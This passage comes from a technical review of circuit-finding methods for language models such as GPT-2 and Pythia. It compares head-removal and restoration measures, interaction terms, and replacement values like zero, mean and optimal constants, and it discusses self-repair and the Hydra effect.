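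Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with two logic gates. In an AND gate, a later component needs both A and B, so removing either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. In an OR gate, the component needs only one of them, so restoring either one brings the behaviour back, but removing only one doesn't break it. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds a third gate, which sums its inputs, and proves that both procedures find all of them. Most methods for finding circuits rely on removal, so they can miss inputs to OR gates.

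Real heads fit this scheme only loosely. Head 10.7 has a positive mediated interaction, like the inputs to an AND gate, but it works against the right answer in both measurements.

### When the two rankings agree

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* ranks all the heads of several models by each measure and compares the rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means the rankings are identical.

| Task and model | How the corrupted prompt differs | Rank correlation |
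|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, GPT-2 small | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | The two names trade places | 0.919 |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | A year now ends in 01 | 0.513 |
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | Three unrelated names | 0.509 |
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 medium | Three unrelated names | 0.15 |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 XL | A year now ends in 01 | 0.10 |

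In the greater-than task, the model completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should assign higher probability to endings above 32.

The rank correlation between the two measures, computed from the published values, is about 0.17 for the 26 heads of the circuit, lower than for all 144 heads. The low correlation over all heads therefore doesn't come only from the measures ranking unimportant heads differently, since they disagree most about the heads that researchers care about.

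Choosing prompts on which the rankings agree, such as those with swapped names, avoids the problem but hides part of the circuit. If every "Mary" becomes "John" and every "John" becomes "Mary", the repeated name is still in the same places, so heads that detect the repetition should write nearly the same thing on both prompts. Exchanging their outputs then changes little. With swapped names, none of the four induction heads is in the top 26 of the removal ranking. One of them, head 5.5, ranks second when the corrupted prompt has three unrelated names.

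The restoration effect also varies so much from prompt to prompt that, for 22 of the 26 circuit heads, its standard deviation is larger than its mean.

### Distance and curvature

A simple inequality accounts for much of this pattern. Let $z$ be the residual stream at the point where the head writes to it, and let $\Psi(z)$ be everything the model does afterwards to turn $z$ into $Y$. Between the corrupted prompt and the clean one, the head's output changes by a vector $\delta_M$ and everything else in the stream changes by $\delta_B$. If the stream is $z'$ on the corrupted prompt, the four runs put it at $z'$, $z'+\delta_M$, $z'+\delta_B$ and $z'+\delta_M+\delta_B$, which are the corners of a parallelogram $P$. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* proves that

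$$\text{mediated interaction}=\delta_M^{\top}\,\bar H\,\delta_B,\qquad
|\text{mediated interaction}|\le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max_{z\in P}\|\nabla^2\Psi(z)\|.$$

Here $\nabla^2\Psi$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$, which measures how sharply the function bends, and $\bar H$ is the average of this matrix over the parallelogram. The mediated interaction is at most the product of how far the head moves, how far everything else moves, and how sharply the downstream function bends between the four runs.

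Suppose the later layers multiply two numbers, so that $\Psi=z_1z_2$. The head moves $z_1$ from 0 to 2, and the rest of the model moves $z_2$ from 0 to 3. Either change alone leaves the output at 0, but both together raise it to 6, so the mediated interaction is 6. The curvature of this function is 1 everywhere, so the bound is also 2 × 3 × 1 = 6. If the head moves $z_1$ only half as far, the interaction falls to 3.

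If $\Psi$ is affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant, it has no curvature, so the mediated interaction is zero over any distance. The interaction is also zero whenever the head's movement and the movement of the rest contribute separate terms to the output, even if each term is curved.

The inequality explains why agreement is so high when the two prompts differ by one word. It sets only an upper limit, so a large movement does not imply a large interaction. But in the experiment, the mediated interaction did grow roughly in proportion to the distance as the outputs of six heads moved gradually from their clean values to their corrupted ones.

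The mediated interaction almost vanishes in some artificial models, such as those made with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. Researchers use these models to test methods for finding circuits because they know the right answer in advance. In 99 of 129 compiled programs, the mediated interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every input. Tracr stores each variable of the program in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. An interaction can appear only if an operation combines the changed variable with something else that also changes, for example by comparing two counts. Good results on these models are therefore little evidence that a method can handle the interactions that make the two rankings diverge in GPT-2.

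### Adding up the terms for many heads

The mediated interaction belongs to one head. Removing several heads brings in interactions among them as well, and *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* and Gong and colleagues both write the joint effect as an exact sum of all these terms. For three heads, with $E$ for the effect of removing a set and $I$ for an interaction, the sum is

$$E_{ABC}=E_A+E_B+E_C+I_{AB}+I_{AC}+I_{BC}+I_{ABC}.$$

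A pair's interaction is its joint effect minus the two single effects, as before. The last term is whatever the single heads and pairs leave unexplained:

$$I_{ABC}=E_{ABC}-E_{AB}-E_{AC}-E_{BC}+E_A+E_B+E_C.$$

The expansion is exact for any model because each new term accounts for the error left by the earlier ones, but any of the terms may be large, including the late ones. Suppose three heads, A, B and C, each write 2, and the output is their sum with a cap of 2. Removing any one or two of them changes nothing, so the single effects and pair interactions are all zero. Removing all three lowers the output by 2, so $I_{ABC}=2$. A researcher who tested only single heads and pairs would wrongly conclude that none of these heads matters.

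Head 11.2, the backup whose effect changes most when the name movers are removed, may be a milder case. Removing 9.9 alone changes 11.2's effect by only 0.008, but removing all three name movers changes it by 0.596. Nearly all of that change must therefore involve the other two name movers, alone or in combination with each other or with 9.9.

The number of terms doubles with every head we add. Three heads give 7 terms, and the 26 heads of the circuit give about 67 million. All 144 heads of GPT-2 small give $2^{144}-1$ terms, or about $2.2\times10^{43}$. These include the 144 single effects that researchers usually report, 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples.

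### Removing the circuit costs more than removing every head

We can also treat a whole group of heads as one part and use the expansion for two parts. The first part is the circuit of 26 heads, and the second is the other 118. On 1,000 prompt pairs, removing each part separately and then both together gave these results:

| Heads removed | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The circuit (26 heads) | 4.75 |
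| The other heads (118) | 1.44 |
| All heads (144) | 3.68 |

Removing every head reduces performance less than removing the circuit alone. This was true on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so a few unusual prompts don't explain the result. The interaction between the two parts is 3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44, or about −2.52 when calculated from the unrounded values.

The corrupted prompt contains neither name and the generator picks names at random, so its logit difference should average about zero. The intact model's logit difference must therefore be about 3.7, and removing the circuit lowers it to about −1, which means the model prefers "John". The other 118 heads cause that preference. They add 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit is present but lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is absent. A likely reason is that these heads still process the clean prompt, where "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once,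 though the experiment did not test this.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) reports a similar result for connections between components rather than whole heads. On both the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, knocking out the complete model did less harm than knocking out the proposed circuit.

This matters for how researchers score a circuit. A common test, called faithfulness, is to remove everything outside the circuit and measure the loss, which here is 1.44, or more than a third of the behaviour. Another natural test is to remove the circuit and measure the share of the behaviour that disappears, which here would be 4.75 / 3.68, or 129%. Both figures are correct. The circuit can account for more than the whole behaviour by the second test and still not fully reproduce it alone, because the interaction is large and negative.

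### Heads that feed other heads

The nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads feed the four S-inhibition heads. All 36 pairs with one head from each set have negative interactions, ranging from −0.004 to −0.503.

The largest interaction is between the induction head 5.5 and the S-inhibition head 8.6. Removing 5.5 alone has an effect of 1.08 and removing 8.6 alone has an effect of 1.21, but removing both has an effect of about 1.79, less than the sum of 2.30. Once 5.5 is gone, the effect of removing 8.6 falls from 1.21 to 0.71, because 8.6 has less of the signal to pass on. Some effect remains, presumably because other heads still supply part of the signal. This is called serial dependence. The two heads are stages of the same route, so each contributes less when the other is missing, and adding their single effects counts part of that route twice.

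Serial dependence can also produce a positive interaction. The S-inhibition heads steer the two negative name movers as well, and all eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover have positive interactions. Removing 8.6, for example, changes the effect of removing 10.7 from −1.25 to −0.62, an interaction of +0.63. The later head still depends on the earlier one, but here the later head's output harms performance. Removing 8.6 therefore also removes some of that harm, so 8.6 looks less useful in the intact model than it would if 10.7 were absent.

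### A map of ten heads

These pairs were measured with all the other heads in place. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) instead measured each pair under every combination of the other heads in a small group. They chose ten heads from the circuit: three name movers, all four S-inhibition heads, and one each of the induction, duplicate-token and previous-token heads. They ran the model with each of the 1,024 subsets of these heads, replacing the others with their mean outputs.

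For any pair of heads, the other eight can be kept or removed in 256 combinations, and the pair has an interaction in each. Aghilar and colleagues record two extremes. *Synergy* is the largest gain from having both heads beyond the sum of their separate gains, which corresponds to a negative interaction when heads are removed. *Redundancy* is the largest shortfall below that sum, which corresponds to a positive interaction.

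They treat the two separately because a single signed number can hide both. Their proof uses three switches and an output that is 1 when an odd number of them are on. No pair of switches shows an interaction when the results are averaged over the third switch, but the interaction appears when the third is fixed.

| Roles of the two heads | Pairs | Mean synergy | Mean redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
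| Both name movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Both S-inhibition | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Induction and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Induction and previous-token | 1 | 0.282 | 0.000 |
| Induction and duplicate-token | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |

Most of the map fits the known circuit. Heads at successive stages show synergy, as expected if later heads depend on earlier ones. The induction head and the duplicate-token head, which send the same signal by different routes, show only redundancy. Aghilar and colleagues' figures show more synergy than redundancy among both the name movers and the S-inhibition heads, although they write that heads with the same role are mainly redundant with one another. Each number is an extreme over 256 settings, so it shows what can happen between two heads, which may be far from what happens in the intact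 model.

The word "redundancy" can also mislead. The S-inhibition heads and the negative name movers do different jobs, yet they come out as strongly redundant in a larger map of 26 heads. A better explanation for their positive interactions is that the harm done by the negative name movers depends on the S-inhibition heads, as with heads 8.6 and 10.7.

Aghilar and colleagues also score each head by what it adds when the other nine are removed. The previous-token head 4.11 scores −0.02 on this test, although by ordinary removal it has the seventh-largest effect of all 144 heads. Their description of 4.11 as nearly invisible to tests of single heads is therefore true only of tests that add a head back.

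The same score for name mover 9.9 is −0.05, although its restoration effect is 2.575. This is probably because restoration copies in an output that 9.9 computed on the clean prompt, after the S-inhibition heads had steered it to "Mary". In the ten-head experiment, 9.9 has to compute its output without them. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a restored component has already received clean input from every earlier layer. Part of the 2.575 therefore comes from earlier heads.

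### Are interactions worth measuring?

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* argues that researchers should use interactions as evidence about how a model works rather than try to eliminate them. It takes this view from epidemiology, citing *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*. It mentions a medical study in which alcohol seemed to promote a stomach infection in younger people and prevent it in older ones, which is more useful to know than the average effect.

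The greater-than task in GPT-2 small is a good example. Earlier work had described the model's first MLP layers mostly as a chain, each relying on those before it. In a pure chain, every pair would have a negative interaction, like the S-inhibition heads and the heads that feed them. But removing MLP 1 reduces performance by 0.374, removing MLP 2 reduces it by 0.517, and removing both reduces it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. The two layers evidently do some of the same work, which removing each one alone would not have revealed.

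Interactions are harder to interpret when nobody already knows what each head does. A head's mediated interaction combines its relations with everything else in the model, so it can't be used to identify which other head it interacts with. Backup head 10.10 has a value of −0.37 but hardly responds when the name movers are removed, while 11.2 has a value of 0.00 and responds more than any other backup. The signs made sense on this task largely because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what each group of heads does. They might not make sense in a model whose heads have less distinct roles.

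For each pair of prompts, measuring the removal effects of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small takes 146 runs, including one on the corrupted prompt to record the replacement values. Adding the restoration effects brings this to 290, so measuring every head's mediated interaction takes only about twice as many runs as the usual experiment. The extra runs seem well worthwhile, since a large interaction is a sign that the head's rank depends on the direction of the test. Measuring all pairs of heads takes another 10,296 runs, and OPT-66B has about 10.6 million pairs. When the question concerns one known group, Gong and colleagues' method needs only two runs per candidate, though it doesn't give the separate terms.

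Another option is to estimate the interactions from a sample. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) removed random sets of heads from a few layers of Llama-3.1-8B at a time and recorded its accuracy on history questions. They fitted decision trees to the results and used the trees to identify the strongest interactions. Models pruned using these estimates were more accurate than models pruned using purely additive scores. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the variation in the last layers than in the first. The method works best when a strong interaction among several heads comes with weaker ones among some of them, so it would work poorly on a case like the three switches. Butler and colleagues also concede that interactions are harder to interpret than single scores.

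*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach by treating interactions between heads as noise. It also removes random sets of heads, but fits a model in which each head has one fixed effect and most effects are zero. This method needs up to 50 times fewer evaluations than testing heads one by one. In Llama and Qwen models, removing as few as five of the selected heads lowered performance on the target task by up to 60%, with little damage to unrelated tasks.

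This is strong evidence that additive scores can find a few critical heads, but much weaker evidence that the effects of heads add up. The scores can rank the most important heads first even if they predict the effects of groups poorly. They also differ from ordinary single-head effects, because other heads are missing in every run. If a head has a backup, the runs in which the backup is also missing can raise its score, so the method may pick up some interactions without estimating them. When Bair and colleagues kept the selected heads and removed most of the others, the models performed poorly.

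## Indirect objects again: six values to put in a removed head's place

The studies of the indirect-object task replaced a removed head's output with different values. Wang and colleagues used means, Gong and colleagues mostly used zero, and *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* used the output from a matched prompt. There is no neutral way to run the model without the head, because the later layers always receive some vector in its place, even if that vector is zero. Each choice defines a different treatment, so the average effects can differ even if the rest of the experiment is identical.

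The choice of replacement value can affect how well removing heads identifies the backups. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by the effect of removing them one at a time, the AUC for finding the backups was 0.603 with zero, 0.691 with the output from another prompt, and 0.753 with the mean.

### What each value preserves

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares six replacement values on this task in GPT-2 small. Let $a(x)$ be the head's output on prompt $x$, let $X'$ be another prompt drawn independently from the same collection, and let $\pi(x)$ be the counterfactual version of $x$, with three unrelated names.

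| Replacement | Value | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | Nothing, not even the part of the output that is the same on every prompt |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[a(X')]$ | The head's average output on the task |
| Resample | $a(X')$ | A real output in full detail, but from the wrong prompt |
| Counterfactual | $a(\pi(x))$ | Whatever the head writes on both versions of the prompt |
| Counterfactual mean | $\mathbb{E}[a(\pi(X'))]$ | The head's average output when no name is repeated |
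| Optimal | $a^*$ | A constant, fitted to disturb the model's predictions as little as possible |

They computed the means and fitted the constants separately for each token position. They didn't replace the head's output at the start-of-text marker, since it is the same for every prompt.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average and the deviation from that average. Replacing the output with zero removes both parts, while replacing it with the mean removes only the deviation. Suppose a head writes 5.1 on half the prompts and 4.9 on the other half. Replacing its output with the mean changes it by 0.1, while replacing it with zero changes it by about 5. If the later layers rely on getting roughly 5, zero will do a lot of damage even though the head's output hardly varies between prompts. That damage matters if we want to delete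 the head from the model, but not if we want to know which heads carry information about the prompt.

Counterfactual replacement is the only one of the six whose value depends on the prompt, so Li and Janson call it a partial ablation and the other five total ablations. The counterfactual prompt has the same sentence pattern as the original, so replacing a head that only tracks the pattern would have no effect. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) notes more generally that this method misses any part of a circuit whose activations differ between pairs of prompts but not within a pair, even if the task depends on it. Wang and colleagues' removal was also partial in this sense, because they took a separate mean for each sentence pattern.

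### Deletion and spoofing

A replacement can harm the model by taking away information that later layers need, which Li and Janson call *deletion*, or by giving those layers false information, which they call *spoofing*.

Suppose there are only two prompts, equally common, and only one head carries information to the later layers about which one the model was given. On the first prompt the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.99 and "John" 0.01, and on the second it does the reverse. If the replacement conveys nothing about the prompt (deletion), the model should give each name 0.5. If the replacement on the first prompt is the head's output from the second (spoofing), the model will give "John" 0.99, which is much worse than giving each name 0.5.

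Li and Janson measure the harm by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the intact model's probabilities $p$ and the altered model's probabilities $q$:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The measure is zero when the two agree and grows as they diverge. In the example, deletion gives 0.64 and spoofing gives 4.50. Resample replacement draws the correct prompt half the time and the wrong one otherwise, so it averages 2.25, more than three times the harm from deletion.

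Spoofing can also occur less obviously, when the replacement clashes with what the other heads write. The later layers then receive a combination that no text produced in training, and they can respond erratically. This is the usual objection to zero, since a head hardly ever writes exactly zero during training and the later layers have had no chance to learn that it means "no information". Zero also changes the scaling of the residual stream, which is a separate problem. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for the model and repeats its main experiments with means.

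The same objection applies to the mean. A head that writes only +3 or −3, equally often, has a mean of 0, which it never writes. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* acknowledges that mean replacement can take a model outside its normal range and have unpredictable effects. It uses the method anyway, partly because a stricter test was much harder to pass.

Li and Janson think being outside the training distribution is the wrong thing to worry about. The values inside a network are so closely tied to one another that changing almost any of them creates a combination that never occurred in training. Many of these combinations are harmless, because the later layers treat the new value just like the old one. An ordinary value, however, can mislead, as in the example of the two prompts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025)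 makes a similar distinction. It finds that many kinds of intervention produce unnatural activations, and separates harmless cases, such as changes in directions that later layers ignore, from "pernicious" ones that activate pathways the model does not normally use.

Training the model with dropout can make zero neutral, because the model learns to treat a zero as a missing part. But Li and Janson point out that this produces a different model from the one we wanted to study. Dropout also favors spreading the same work over many parts, which makes it harder to tell what any one of them does.

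### The constant that does the least damage

Their own proposal starts from a question: what is the best the model could have done without this component? Let $M(x)$ be the intact model's probabilities on prompt $x$, and $M(x,a)$ its probabilities when the head's output is fixed at $a$. Then

$$g(a)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[D\big(M(x)\,\|\,M(x,a)\big)\big],\qquad a^*=\arg\min_a g(a).$$

The function $g(a)$ is the average harm from using the constant $a$ on every prompt. The optimal constant $a^*$ minimizes $g(a)$, and $g(a^*)$ is the optimal loss gap.

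No other replacement that ignores the prompt can have a smaller gap, and the proof is short. Suppose some method draws a replacement $A$, perhaps at random, without regard to the prompt. Because $A$ and the prompt are independent, we can fix $A$ at a particular value $a$ and average over all the prompts, which gives $g(a)$. Averaging over the possible values of $A$ then gives the method's gap:

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_A\big[g(A)\big]\;\ge\; g(a^*).$$

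Every value being averaged is at least $g(a^*)$, so the average is too. For zero and the two means, $A$ has only one possible value. In the two-prompt example, using either of the head's real outputs as a constant gives 2.25, as does drawing between them. A constant that leads to even odds gives 0.64. The proof does not cover counterfactual replacement, where the replacement value depends on the prompt.

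If the later layers were linear and the loss were squared error, the optimal constant would be the mean. In a real model there is no formula for it, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. The result may not be the exact minimum, in which case the true optimal gap is smaller than the one they report.

The loss gap, like Rotman and colleagues' sum of absolute changes, is never negative. Head 10.7, a negative name mover, would therefore have a positive gap even though the model answers more confidently without it.

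### 156 components of GPT-2 small

Li and Janson measured the gap for all 144 heads and the 12 MLP layers.

| Replacement | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
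| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, the gap with zero is nine times the optimal gap, and the gap with the mean is three times the optimal gap. The optimal constant also carries no information about the prompt, so the loss of information can't explain the excess. Li and Janson attribute all of it to spoofing and conclude that spoofing dominates the older measurements. For zero, though, some of the excess may come from removing a constant that the later layers rely on, like the 5 in the earlier example, and "spoofing" is a slightly misleading name for that.

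The figures combine heads with MLP layers, so we can't tell from them how large the differences are for heads alone. An MLP layer is a much bigger part of the model than a head, and a few MLP layers could account for a large share of the average differences.

Despite their correlation of 0.907, counterfactual replacement and the optimal constant can give very different gaps. The two gaps are similar for the median component, but the average counterfactual gap is more than eight times the average optimal gap. Almost all of that difference must come from the half of the components where the two methods agree least. Using the correlation as evidence for the optimal constant is also somewhat circular. Li and Janson treat counterfactual replacement as the best of the older methods, and count its similar rankings in favour of the optimal constant. But where the two disagree, they side with the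 optimal constant. Their reason, stated most plainly in their conference slides, is that counterfactual replacement removes less information and still does more harm, so the extra harm must come from spoofing.

### Is the smallest gap the right one?

Li and Janson's best evidence comes from whole circuits. They compared Wang and colleagues' manual circuit with circuits found by a search algorithm, replacing everything outside each circuit. With mean, resample or counterfactual values, the search found smaller circuits with 84% to 85% less loss than the manual one. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss than the manual one. Wang and colleagues chose their heads after carefully studying what each one does, so a measure that rates their circuit as nearly the best for its size is more believable than one that rates it as poor. Alternatively, fitted constants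 may be flexible enough to make any sensible circuit look good.

The main difficulty is that the optimal gap measures how well the model could do without a head. As the name movers show, this can be a poor guide to what the head does when the model runs normally. All forms of removal have this problem, but the optimal constant makes it worse because the fitting process favours any value that helps the other heads compensate.

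A fitted constant could even activate a mechanism that the model never normally uses. Suppose the right answer is +1 or −1, equally often, and the head and one other component both write it. The later layers use the head's output, and would switch to the other component's only if the head wrote more than 3, which it never does. Replacing the head's output with zero, its mean, reduces the model to chance. Replacing it with 5 makes the later layers use the other component, so every prediction is correct. The optimal gap is therefore zero, even though the model normally gets all its information from the head.

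Li and Janson concede that their method may bring out mechanisms the model did not previously use, but they argue that a model is unlikely to have many dormant mechanisms for a complex task, because such redundancy wastes capacity. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes an earlier demonstration that a related kind of intervention can succeed through a dormant parallel pathway, and a reply disputing how often this happens in practice. The capacity argument is weaker for the indirect-object task, because GPT-2 small has so many heads that can do part of one another's work. However, a constant is the same on every prompt, so it can't itself indicate whether the answer is "Mary" or "John". It can only change how the later layers use information from elsewhere.

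Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether a low loss means that a circuit behaves like the model. They took the 884 of 100,000 prompts on which GPT-2 small chose the wrong name, ran Wang and colleagues' circuit on them with three kinds of replacement for the heads outside it, and counted how often the circuit made the same mistake.

| Replacement outside the circuit | Share of the normal logit difference kept | Same answer when the model is right | Same answer when the model is wrong |
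|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 91% | 100% | 10% |
| Mean | 96% | 99.5% | 15% |
| Resample | 64% | 91% | 41% |

With optimal constants, the circuit gives the correct name on 90% of the prompts that the real model gets wrong. It therefore fails to reproduce what GPT-2 small does on these prompts, even though the loss is low. Zhang and colleagues fitted the constants to match the model's full output, including its mistakes, but the model got only about 1% of the fitting prompts wrong, so those prompts had little influence.

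This result doesn't make resample replacement the better choice. Its higher score on mistakes may be largely noise, because it also changes 9% of the answers that the model gets right. Much of the failure to reproduce mistakes comes from heads missing from the circuit. When Zhang and colleagues restored selected heads at particular positions and used means for the rest, the share of mistakes reproduced on new prompts rose from 14% to 75%. The missing heads evidently carry information that leads to the mistakes and that no constant could have supplied.

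### One good value, or every value?

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) sets almost the opposite standard. It removes pieces of a model's weights, wholly or partly, rather than heads. On a given input, removing the unimportant pieces in any combination and to any degree should ideally leave the output unchanged. The optimal gap is small if the model still performs well with a single uninformative value, whereas this standard requires it to perform well with all the permitted ones. Checking every combination would take far too many runs, so the method samples some of them.

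The stricter test detects pairs of heads that can be removed together but not separately. Suppose head *a* writes +1 or −1 and head *b* always writes the opposite, so the output $a+b$ is always 0. Replacing either head with its mean, 0, moves the output to +1 or −1, a squared error of 1. Replacing both leaves the output at 0, with no error. With effects measured by squared error, the two single effects sum to 2 and the joint effect is 0, so the interaction is −2.

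But this output is a plain sum, and if we keep the signs, the effects of the two heads cancel exactly on every prompt and there is no interaction. A loss gap has no sign, so it can show an interaction even when the model is linear. This is a reason to be careful when using any measure of distance from the intact model, including Li and Janson's, to test whether effects add up.

The optimal constant for one head can change when another head is removed, so removing two heads properly means refitting both constants. The joint effect may then be measured with different constants than the single effects were. Li and Janson had a similar problem with search methods that remove connections one by one. They could not use those methods with optimal constants because refitting the constants for every candidate circuit would have taken too long.

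### Newer models

The choice between zero and the mean seems to matter more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) removed the units that responded most to various points of grammar and compared the loss of accuracy under the two replacements. The losses correlated at 0.988 or more in models from the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral families, but at 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. The correlations in the first five families are probably so high because their average activations are very close to zero, which makes the two replacements nearly the same. However, the experiment used one overall mean for all units, so it doesn't show that each head's own mean is close to zero.

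Results for heads are mixed. Bair and colleagues removed the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for school maths problems. Performance fell by 40.6% when they replaced the heads with zero and by 36.3% when they used the mean, a difference well within the variation between their test samples. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts with worked sums whose answers are all one too high, an error a model can learn to imitate. Removing the heads responsible made the model return to ordinary addition every time, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value specific to the prompt. Because the effect was complete in each case, the replacements had no room to differ.

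In a small experiment on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, however, zeroing a single head cut the activity of a feature that responds to repeated phrases by 57%, but replacing the head's output with its mean raised it by 7%. Zeroing alone would have suggested that this head drives the feature. This is only one head in one model, but it shows that the choice of replacement value can reverse the sign of an effect.

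Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested optimal constants more broadly in *MIB*. They used a fast gradient method to find circuits with three kinds of replacement, and scored how closely circuits of many sizes matched the full model, with 0 as a perfect score.

| Task and model | Counterfactual | Mean | Optimal | Random circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
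| Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.73 |

Counterfactual replacement does best, and the optimal constants are not clearly better than means. But Mueller and colleagues also used counterfactual replacement to do the scoring, which, as they acknowledge, favours circuits found in the same way. They prefer counterfactual replacement because it only gives a component values that the component produces for some input. They also tested a model they had trained to contain a known circuit, where the score doesn't depend on any replacement. The order was reversed in that test, with scores of 0.78 for the mean, 0.77 for optimal constants and 0.73 for counterfactual outputs, where 1 is perfect. These differences are small and come from one artificial model.

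The replacement value can also change which method looks best. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that gradient methods that did well at finding important components with counterfactual replacement did much worse when the replacement value was zero.

Counterfactual replacement needs prompts that match almost word for word, and many behaviours have no such prompts. Li and Janson give the example of "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word shifts everything after it by one position, so the head's output at "city" would replace its output at "in". A fitted constant doesn't need matched prompts and can be the same at every position, but Mueller and colleagues found that fitting constants takes too long in larger models. Using both zero and the mean takes much less compute, adding only one more run per head and prompt once the means are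 known. If the two give different results, as they did in Gemma, the effect of "removing the head" is not yet a well-defined number.

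## Ordinary text in Pythia: later parts of the model compensate

The studies of indirect objects found backup heads using short prompts built from templates, but compensation also occurs on other text. When researchers removed attention layers on factual prompts, and then single heads on ordinary text, later parts of the model again made up for some of the loss. On ordinary text, the amount of compensation varies a great deal from one token to the next, and part of it doesn't come from any head or neuron.

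### Removing whole attention layers

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers one at a time from a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-family model. Their prompts were 1,209 unfinished factual statements, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". To remove a layer, they replaced its output with its output on other prompts. They compared the layer's direct effect on the model's preferred token with its total effect. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller. They had expected it to be at least as large as the direct effect, because removing a layer should also disrupt what later layers compute from its output.

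Later layers compensated for the removal of an attention layer in two ways. In the paper's examples, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer once an earlier attention layer was gone, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the preferred token's logit, also lowered it less after the removal. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

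Wang and colleagues had suggested that dropout was the reason for GPT-2's backup heads. The Pythia model compensates even though it was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general reason for compensation. It could still play a part in GPT-2.

### Single heads on a million tokens

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads rather than a whole attention layer. They used 1 million tokens from the Pile, the varied text collection on which the Pythia models were trained, rather than only factual statements. Their main example is Pythia-1B, but they found similar results in other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B.

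They measured the logit of the token that really comes next in the text, after subtracting the average of all the logits so that a shift common to every token doesn't count. They used resample replacement. They also subtract in the opposite order from the single-head effect, so in their formulas a loss is negative:

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}.$$

$\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit, and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and its replacement, taken from unrelated text, has a direct effect of about zero. The direct effect then changes by −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which is the direct effect (0.5) minus the total effect (0.2).

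Self-repair can be negative. If a head normally lowers the correct token's logit, removing the head should raise that logit, and negative self-repair means the later parts of the model cancel some of the rise. But if the head normally raises the logit, a negative value means the later parts work worse without it. Rushing and Nanda call this breakage and leave it aside.

For many heads in the later layers of these models, removal does less damage on average than the head's direct effect would suggest. Later parts of the model repair only part of the damage. Rushing and Nanda find this reassuring for people who use removal to decide which heads belong in a circuit, because a few heads matter far more than the rest, and halving every head's effect would not change which ones those are. This reasoning holds if repair is roughly equal across heads, which it wasn't on the indirect-object task.

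### How normalisation repairs a logit

Self-repair occurs even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, which is odd because no later head or MLP can compensate. The attention heads and the MLP in each layer of this model run in parallel on the same input, so the last layer's MLP doesn't receive the output of that layer's heads. Only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after them.

The normalisation divides the residual stream by its size. Call this size $S$ in the intact model and $S'$ after the removal. Let $r$ be the final stream, $L$ the unembedding vector of the right token, and $\Delta$ the change in what the head writes. The logit is $\langle r,L\rangle/S$ before the removal and $\langle r+\Delta,L\rangle/S'$ after it. Since the head's direct effect, measured at the original scale, changes by $\langle\Delta,L\rangle/S$, the new logit equals $(S/S')(\text{logit}+\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}})$.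 Subtracting the old logit gives

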